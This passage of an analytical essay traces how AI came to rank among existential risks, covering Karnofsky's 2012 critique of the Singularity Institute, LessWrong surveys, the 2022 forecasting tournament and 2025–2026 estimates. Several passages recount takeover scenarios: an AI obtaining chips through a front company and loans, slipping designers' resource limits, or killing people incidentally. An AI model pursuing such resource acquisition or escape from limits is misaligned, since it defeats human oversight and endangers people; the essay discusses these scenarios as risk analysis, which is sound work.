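If few people are working on a problem, the next researcher may find something important that nobody has tried. A less likely hazard can therefore come first in a ranking by priority. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineered pandemic is twice as likely as AI to end humanity, but the world spends a thousand times as much on preventing it. Suppose also that each doubling of spending on either hazard cuts its risk by a tenth.

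| | Engineered pandemic | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe | 4% | 2% |
| Current spending per year | $1 billion | $1 million |
| Increase in spending from another $1 million a year | 0.1% | 100% |
| Reduction in the chance of catastrophe | 0.0006 percentage points | 0.2 percentage points |

The pandemic ranks first by likelihood, but the extra million dollars reduces existential risk about 330 times as much if it goes to AI.

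That result depends on the last assumption. Perhaps nobody knows enough about future AI to do useful work yet, so doubling the spending would cut the risk by only one part in ten thousand. The extra million would then lower the risk from AI by 0.0002 percentage points, a third of the reduction it would achieve for pandemics, and pandemics would rank first on both measures.

Karnofsky and Tallinn had argued about this in 2011 (GiveWell, 2011). Tallinn said he would like to see tools that made AI development safer, such as hidden tripwires, but admitted that their value was hard to assess because nobody knew how long it would be before they were needed. Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his concern. He thought some of the Singularity Institute's work was like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use.

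### Would a safe superintelligence remove the other risks?

The third argument was that superintelligence could help with other threats, which could give AI priority even if it were not the most dangerous hazard. Bostrom had wanted superintelligence early partly for this reason, and people on the forum LessWrong took up the idea in 2011. One of them imagined a world where other disasters were certain to kill everyone in 2100 unless a safe superintelligence prevented them. Building a safe AI would be the only way to survive in that world, even though AI would not be what killed people if they did nothing about it.

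Another reader answered that a safe AI might take fifty years to build, while some of the other hazards could strike within ten or twenty. People would have to deal with those by other means. If the other hazards together had a 0.2% chance of ending humanity each year (an invented figure), they would have about a 9.5% chance of doing so within fifty years.

The possibility of help from AI is a good reason to work on making it safe, but not necessarily to build it sooner. At the same 0.2% a year, getting a safe superintelligence ten years earlier would avoid about two percentage points of risk. But if hurrying raised the chance of an unsafe one by five points, humanity would be worse off.

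### Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute

Supporters of the institute had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate it. GiveWell (2010) had already declined to call it a strong opportunity for donors. Karnofsky published his full reasons on LessWrong on 11 May 2012.

He considered reducing the risk of global catastrophes, particularly those that might cause extinction, a fairly promising cause. He also thought that releasing an extremely powerful AI to act on its own would probably end in disaster, even if its makers had tried to give it good goals. He imagined a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checking a formal argument that such a machine was safe, and still put the chance of a bad outcome above 90%. He reasoned that the definition of safety might be wrong or the machine might misunderstand the world, and that complex plans usually fail if nobody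 can test and correct them.

Karnofsky's main alternative was what he called a "tool", an advanced AI that would work like Google Maps, which compares routes and displays the best one but does not drive the car. He thought such an AI could calculate which action would best achieve some aim and explain it for people to accept or reject. It could even help researchers work out how to make more independent systems safe. He complained that the institute had neglected this possibility and was encouraging people to build "agents", which act on their own conclusions.

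He also expected the future to differ so much from the institute's scenario that its theory of friendly and unfriendly goals would probably be useless. He put the chance of this above 90%. He thought that if the theory did make any difference, it would increase the risk of extinction by promoting a dangerous approach.

These objections mostly concern whether donors should give the institute priority. Someone could rank AI first by likelihood and agree with all of them. Karnofsky mentioned that "other risks to humanity" might be closer than AI, but only as a minor point. He wrote that he would have found the institute's case strong if the only objections had been this one and a few others already under discussion.

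Karnofsky rejected two arguments that supporters had used to avoid such doubts. The first argument was that the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. He called this a form of "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger gets your money by promising an absurdly large reward that you can't quite rule out. He noted that the institute's most prominent figures rejected the argument too. The second was that nobody else was working on the problem. He replied that donors could set money aside for existential risk until a better organisation appeared.

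The rest of Karnofsky's critique was about competence. He thought the institute had few impressive endorsements and spent too little of its time on research. It had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, which was 22% of that year's budget.

### The institute's answers

Muehlhauser, who had become the institute's executive director, read a draft of the critique and agreed with its complaints about the institute's past management. He thought that other complaints, including the one about tools, were mistaken but that the institute had not answered them clearly in writing. In the discussion beneath *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he recalled phoning the institute's advisers after his appointment and hearing that it had never asked them for advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation.

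It was apparently also Yudkowsky who accepted, in an early reply, that tools might be somewhat safer than agents. But he argued that the mathematics of a powerful tool would be nearly as hard to get right, and that a mistake in either could be fatal. Another reader pointed out that people might carry out a long and complicated plan without understanding it, and so hand over control to the machine that had written it.

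A systems administrator gave the most practical answer. When one of his programs answered a question reliably, he let it act on the answer, and eventually he left it running in the background with as little human input as possible. The implied prediction, that people would let AI tools act on their own answers, has held up well. Anthropic's 2026 experiment on AI supervision, for instance, relied on agents. Karnofsky was right that advanced AI could be useful for safety research, but developers did not keep it as a tool that only gave advice.

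### The argument that AI was a low priority

*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, which appeared on LessWrong in November 2011, challenged the ranking more directly. One reader congratulated its author on apparently being the first community member to dissent. The author doubted that the probability of an intelligence explosion was even as high as 1%. If it were 1% and every explosion ended in extinction, the risk from AI would still equal the Oxford survey's median estimate for nuclear war.

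The author argued, as Thorstad later did, that discoveries might become harder to find as intelligence grew. Many discoveries also depend on luck or on slow experience of the world. Even a perfect computer copy of a toddler could not quickly learn to manipulate adults, because it would need years of practice with them.

The author also asked why no program had learned to play chess well from the rules alone. The question was reasonable in 2011, but DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to do so in 2017.

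The more original arguments concern resources and goals. Without advanced nanotechnology, an AI would have to get its chips from factories run by people, who might become suspicious. Its designers would also probably limit the time, space and energy it could use. A machine that made paperclips could threaten humanity only if its designers were skilled enough to give it the power to take over the world and careless enough to forget those limits.

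Readers replied that an AI could set up a plausible company and borrow money to buy what it needed, and that it could also use the huge number of computers that already existed. One added that a machine that understood the world well might be extremely destructive without improving itself at all. This last reply is the best, because a low probability of an intelligence explosion does not imply an equally low probability of an AI catastrophe.

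The post also used the lack of visible alien activity in space to compare AI with other hazards. If civilisations were common and many had built a superintelligence that destroyed them and then used up the resources of other star systems, astronomers ought to see signs of this, but they don't. The author therefore suggested that unfriendly AI could not be the most dangerous existential risk.

The silence is stronger evidence against such machines than against nuclear war or disease, which could end a civilisation without leaving a trace visible from another star. But it is weak evidence if civilisations like ours are very rare, because there would be few machines to see. And if an expanding machine had reached the Earth long ago, humans would probably not have evolved, so we would not be here to notice it.

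### What LessWrong readers thought

LessWrong was a very sympathetic audience for the Singularity Institute. Many of its readers knew the "Sequences", the long series of essays by Yudkowsky around which the forum had grown. Its annual survey asked which disaster was "most likely to wipe out greater than 90% of humanity before the year 2100". Scott Alexander published the first results in December 2011, in *2011 Survey Results*. The table also includes the 2012 and 2013 surveys and *2014 Survey Results*.

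| Disaster | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 17.8% | 23.0% | 22.8% | 20.6% |
| Unfriendly AI | 16.5% | 13.5% | 14.2% | 16.2% |
| Nuclear war | 13.9% | 13.1% | 12.8% | 15.8% |
| Environmental collapse | 13.3% | 14.5% | 15.3% | 14.5% |
| Economic or political collapse | 12.3% | 11.6% | 10.7% | 10.0% |
| Natural pandemic | 8.2% | 8.4% | 8.8% | 7.5% |
| Nanotechnology | 4.2% | 4.1% | 3.5% | 3.1% |
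| Asteroid | 4.2% | 3.6% | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| Number of people surveyed | 1,090 | 1,195 | 1,636 | 1,503 |

(The 2011 results give 12.3% for environmental collapse, but its 145 votes come to 13.3%.)

AI never came first in the forum's surveys. It was second in 2011, 14 votes behind engineered pandemics, third in 2012 and 2013, and second again in 2014. Anyone could answer, so the respondents were not a representative sample even of the forum's readers, and about half of those who took the 2012 survey had never posted anything.

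One reader thought the 2011 result looked bad for the Singularity Institute, since 38.5% of respondents had read at least three-quarters of the Sequences but only 16.5% chose AI. Another replied that if 83.5% had chosen it, critics would have accused the forum of groupthink.

The wording probably lowered AI's position. A disaster that killed 90% of people would leave hundreds of millions alive, so the question did not measure extinction, where AI had its highest ranking at Oxford. The question also covered only the period up to 2100. In 2011 the median guess for the date of the singularity was 2080, and a quarter of those who gave a date put it at 2150 or later. Those people could have thought AI was the greatest long-run danger and still chosen something else.

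A reader who analysed 822 of the 2011 responses found that the forum's more committed members were more likely to choose AI. The measure of commitment combined time in the community, reading of the Sequences, and "karma", the points members earn when others like their posts. The arguments may have persuaded people who studied them, or people who already agreed may have been more likely to stay, but the survey doesn't show which.

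Readers' donations suggest a different ranking. In 2013, respondents who answered the question gave an average of $307 a year to MIRI, as the Singularity Institute was by then called, and the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. They gave an average of $6 to all other existential-risk charities. In 2014 the averages were $512 and $62.50. A few large donors account for much of this, since at least three-quarters of respondents gave nothing to either group, and some of the money was for teaching. But in the 2014 survey, average agreement with MIRI's mission was 3.9 out of 5, although fewer than one in six respondents had named AI as the most likely disaster. Many evidently thought that work on AI was worthwhile without thinking that AI was the most likely danger.

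## How have later estimates ranked AI?

Like the LessWrong surveys, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014) did not rank AI first. This policy brief, by Bostrom, Beckstead, the philosopher Toby Ord and four others, covers four technologies that could cause a worldwide catastrophe: synthetic biology, geoengineering, distributed manufacturing (3D printing is an early form) and artificial general intelligence. The group thought that synthetic biology and AI could also threaten human survival, but did not say which was more dangerous. They quoted AI researchers' estimate of a 7% chance of an AI catastrophe and gave no matching figure for synthetic biology.

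### The first numbers, hazard by hazard

Aird (2020) collected published estimates of existential risk in a public database. After the 2008 Oxford survey, in which AI tied for first, the next entry that compares AI with several other hazards is a 2015 report by Pamlin and Armstrong. They estimated a 0% to 10% chance that AI would permanently destroy civilisation or kill everyone within a century. AI ranks far above nuclear war and climate change at the top of that range, but below both at the bottom.

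The first clear ranking in the database is from Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord estimated the chance that each hazard would cause an existential catastrophe by 2120 and put the total at about one in six. James Fodor replied the same year with much lower figures for AI and engineered pandemics.

| | AI | Engineered pandemic | Nuclear war | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | 0–10% | 0.01% or less | 0.005% | 0.01% |
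| Ord, 2020 | 10% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Fodor, 2020 | 0.05% | 0.0002% | no estimate | no estimate |

Ord offered his figures only to show the right order of magnitude. His estimate for AI is a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war, so AI would still rank higher even if the figures were far off. But it is only about three times his estimate for engineered pandemics, a difference within his margin of error.

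Fodor's figure for AI is 200 times lower than Ord's but 250 times his own figure for pandemics. His two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the AI figure covers any existential catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals, while the pandemic figure covers only extinction. Fodor also asked readers not to take either number very seriously.

Agreement between such estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Aird warned that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers. Ord had also written the 2014 brief with Bostrom. Some estimators acknowledged that their figures were rough. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that failure to give AI the right goals reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, but he called this "kind of a random number".

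### The forecasting tournament of 2022

The most systematic comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. One of its aims was to find out whether people with opposing views could change one another's minds.

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on political and economic questions that would be settled within a couple of years. The experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, biology, existential risk in general or other subjects. The institute recruited them partly through organisations that work on existential risk, so the experts were not a representative sample of their fields. Participants first made their own forecasts, then joined teams that exchanged arguments and wrote up the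 case for higher and lower numbers.

Because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, the institute used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others best got the highest scores. Participants could also win prizes for good written arguments.

Reciprocal scoring rewards people for knowing what others think, and those people may or may not be good at predicting what will happen. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that high scorers were less worried. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, against 0.38% for all superforecasters. But superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers, which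 may just show that they are a small group who often talk to each other.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population below 5,000. The table gives the median estimates for 2100. The totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the other estimates come from Hadshar, the Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, and Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. "Domain experts" are experts in the risk being estimated, such as AI experts for AI.

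| Hazard | Extinction, domain experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Catastrophe, domain experts | Catastrophe, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 12% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 8% | 4% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 0.85% | 1% |
| Any cause | 6% | 1% | 20% | 9% |

Experts' and superforecasters' estimates both ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction. The AI experts' estimate for AI was three times the biology experts' estimate for engineered pathogens and more than five times the nuclear experts' estimate for nuclear weapons. The superforecasters' estimate for AI was five times their estimate for nuclear weapons and 38 times their estimate for engineered pathogens.

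The experts' estimates of extinction risk were about eight times as high as the superforecasters' for AI, seven times for nuclear weapons and a hundred times for engineered pathogens. In percentage points, though, the gap was largest for AI.

Superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons as the most likely cause of a catastrophe, almost twice as likely as AI. AI ranks higher when only extinction counts, as it did in 2008. The superforecasters' median estimates imply that about 18% of AI catastrophes would lead to human extinction, compared with about 2% of nuclear ones. Several teams noted that a nuclear war would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and that people on remote islands or in the Arctic might survive. Some forecasters argued that people in remote places might survive an AI catastrophe too, because an AI would have little reason to hunt down millions of them. Others answered that an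 AI might kill them without hunting them, for example by cooling the planet to suit its own needs.

### How far the tournament supports the ranking

In the columns for domain experts, different people answered for each hazard (29 AI experts, 13 nuclear experts and 7 biology experts), so the columns do not show any one person's ranking. If specialists tend to exaggerate the risk from their own subject, and AI specialists do so most, AI could come first for that reason alone.

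Non-specialists also answered the nuclear question, which gives some idea of how much being a specialist matters. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction at 0.55%, between the 0.7% from general existential-risk experts and the 0.19% from the remaining experts. College graduates in a separate survey put it at 2%.

The superforecasters' estimates are better evidence for a ranking, since mostly the same people judged every hazard, but the comparison with engineered pathogens is still weak. The institute kept that question out of the main tournament because participants might have come up with dangerous ideas while discussing it. It asked for estimates only in surveys before and after the tournament, without written reasons. Only half of the 14 biology experts answered the second survey, and eight of the original 14 were graduate students. Williams states that every group considered biological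 risk the least likely cause of extinction, but the domain experts' medians put engineered pathogens above nuclear weapons.

The superforecasters' estimates are also consistent with a top risk other than AI. Their medians for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters add up to less than 0.5%, but they put the total risk at 1%, and the difference is larger than their estimate for AI. This may be partly because medians don't have to add up, but it may also mean that many of them saw a risk from a source the tournament did not ask about.

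The absolute levels are even less certain. In the institute's survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the survey asked for odds (such as one in a million) instead of percentages. In the discussion beneath the announcement, an institute employee thought superforecasters and experts would be less prone to this, which is plausible, but the tournament did not test it. The ranking of the hazards is more reliable than the numbers, because participants answered in percentages for all of them.

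Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's view. If the disagreement had been due to facts that only one side knew, their views would probably have converged somewhat.

The institute also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the hazards, and then the time of 100 new researchers. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time. For a third question, participants divided $50 billion in an imagined world with no existing efforts against catastrophe. In their final answers, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk and the second most to AI. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the time, even though they thought it deserved less money overall than nuclear risk.

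### How the forecasts have fared since

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than domain experts, though both groups had underestimated it. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Across four such measures of progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%.

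The risk estimates depended on the speed of AI progress. In the survey after the tournament, participants considered a scenario in which artificial general intelligence (cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy just as profoundly) arrived by 2070. Under that scenario, the superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%.

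As of late 2026, such AI seems likely to arrive well before 2070, so the superforecasters' reasoning now supports an estimate nearer to 1% than to 0.38%. If their estimate for nuclear weapons stayed the same, the estimated risk from AI would rise from five times that of nuclear weapons to about 13 times. The nuclear estimate might also change, since advanced AI could make nuclear war more or less likely, which the forecasters listed among their uncertainties.

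The superforecasters were wrong about how quickly AI would progress, but they could still be right that it will probably be safe. Over all 38 questions, they were about as accurate as the domain experts, and the institute found no significant link between a person's accuracy and their view of long-run risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026 both groups expected AI to have a greater impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. In the next survey, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked for the chance that more than 10% of humanity would die in a catastrophe from any source, and the chance that this would happen in a catastrophe directly caused by AI. The answers can show how much of the total risk people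 attribute to AI, but not how they rank AI against pandemics or nuclear war.

Experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). In 2022 the tournament's AI experts had given 0.35% and 5% for the same dates. On these figures, faster progress has not led to higher expert estimates. However, the two groups had different members, and the tournament drew more heavily on people who already worked on existential risk.

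### Views in 2025 and 2026

Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to run the Cambridge centre, does not put AI first in *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a peer-reviewed literature survey and the fullest recent comparison of hazards. His firmest conclusion is about natural hazards. Researchers have used the survival record of early humans and their relatives, much as Bostrom did, to estimate that the chance of natural extinction is below one in 870,000 per year, or roughly 0.01% per century. The record is an imperfect guide because modern civilisation may be more fragile than early human groups were.

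He finds it hard to see how other hazards would kill everyone. Nuclear war could kill billions through famine, but it seems unlikely to cause extinction directly. Two biosecurity researchers judged extinction by an engineered disease extremely unlikely, while Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from one at one in thirty. Among AI scenarios, he links loss of control over a superhuman AI most directly to extinction, though many leading researchers consider that outcome highly unlikely too.

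He thinks instead that technologies nobody has yet developed "plausibly represent the greatest direct risk of human extinction". New inventions have repeatedly made greater destruction possible, and there is no reason to think the list is complete. He also argues that one disaster might leave humanity unable to deal with the next, so asking which single hazard is worst may miss much of the danger. These are good reasons for humility about any ranking. But "unknown technology" covers many inventions, and their combined risk could exceed AI's even if AI were more dangerous than any one of them.

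The forum post *Is it so much to ask* is more pessimistic. It puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 50% for AI, 3% for unknown risks, 1% for an engineered pandemic and 0.3% for nuclear war, but describes these numbers as poorly thought out and only weakly endorsed.

Most well-known recent estimates are about AI alone. In a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, which Ó hÉigeartaigh cites, between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was worded, gave advanced AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction or something equally bad. In another survey, which Sandle (2026) covered in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems. Neither result shows whether these researchers consider engineered viruses more or less dangerous than AI.

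The same is true of the warnings by prominent researchers in autumn 2026:

- **Evan Hubinger**, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans at more than 10% within the next decade. Shendruk (2026) quotes him in *Stop trusting the extinction math*.
- **Paul Christiano** saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.
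- **Buck Shlegeris**, a safety researcher, gave a chance of perhaps 20% that within a year misaligned AI would stop people from living normally. Wennerberg (2026) quotes the estimate in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*.

Only Hubinger's figure is a probability of extinction. Christiano's covers a loss of control, which people might survive, and Shlegeris's includes collateral damage such as a major war. Hubinger's 10% in a decade is far above any of the tournament's estimates for other hazards. If that figure is right and those estimates are roughly right, AI ranks first, but this comparison combines one person's number for AI with other people's numbers for everything else.

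Shendruk objects that figures like Hubinger's sound scientific but have no data behind them. The objection fairly describes how people arrive at these figures, but estimates of extinction from engineered viruses have the same weakness.

### Explanations of AI's rise

Some critics attribute AI's prominence to who was making the estimates. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who cites Beard and Torres (2024) for a history of the field, describes several such criticisms. One is that Bostrom's idea of a desirable future owes a lot to transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology, and that most people may not share that idea. If so, people who hoped machine intelligence would transform the world would naturally be the first to worry about it going wrong. Another criticism is that concern for humanity as a whole, or for people who don't yet exist, draws attention away from those already suffering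 disasters, particularly marginalised and indigenous peoples.

The technology critic Paris Marx, whom Wennerberg quotes, considers AI apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that exaggerates the power of companies' products and minimises their more ordinary harms. Commercial interest might explain some of the publicity in the 2020s, but it is a poor explanation for the years from 2010 to 2013 because the Singularity Institute had no AI product to sell.

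Community ties are a better explanation. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has taken a strong interest in AI risk. Money also came from the same circles, including Tallinn's donation to the Cambridge centre and LessWrong readers' gifts to the Singularity Institute. People who share friends, funders and reading lists tend to give similar estimates, so those estimates represent fewer independent opinions than they appear to.

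Who stayed in the tournament may also have affected its results. Just over half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A reader of the institute's announcement suggested that experts willing to spend months thinking about human extinction might be unusually open to strange ideas, and so more easily persuaded that AI could cause it.

These histories are a reason to give less weight to agreement within the community and more to people outside it, but they don't settle whether the ranking is correct. The superforecasters are the best available test, since few had ties to effective altruism, and they also ranked AI as the top extinction risk. Community ties might therefore explain part of the eightfold gap between the groups' estimates, but they probably don't explain why both ranked AI first.

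### What the estimates imply about the earlier authors

Chalmers, Bostrom and the Cambridge founders made no ranking between 2010 and 2013 that later estimates could confirm. Ord and both groups in the tournament have since agreed with the 2013 forum reply that called AI the largest existential risk.

Muehlhauser and Salamon's claim that human extinction is the default outcome of advanced AI has much less support. Asked to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, the tournament's AI experts gave a median probability of 7% for extinction by 2200, and the superforecasters gave 3%. A default outcome should be more likely than not, so these estimates are compatible with the claim only if the forecasters expected people to prevent the default, for instance by learning to control AI or by never giving it enough power to cause extinction.

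Humanity's survival to 2100 would be weak evidence about which estimate was better. Someone who gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction before then would have given a 97% chance that it would not, and someone who said 0.38% would have given a 99.62% chance. Survival would therefore favour the lower estimate by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1.
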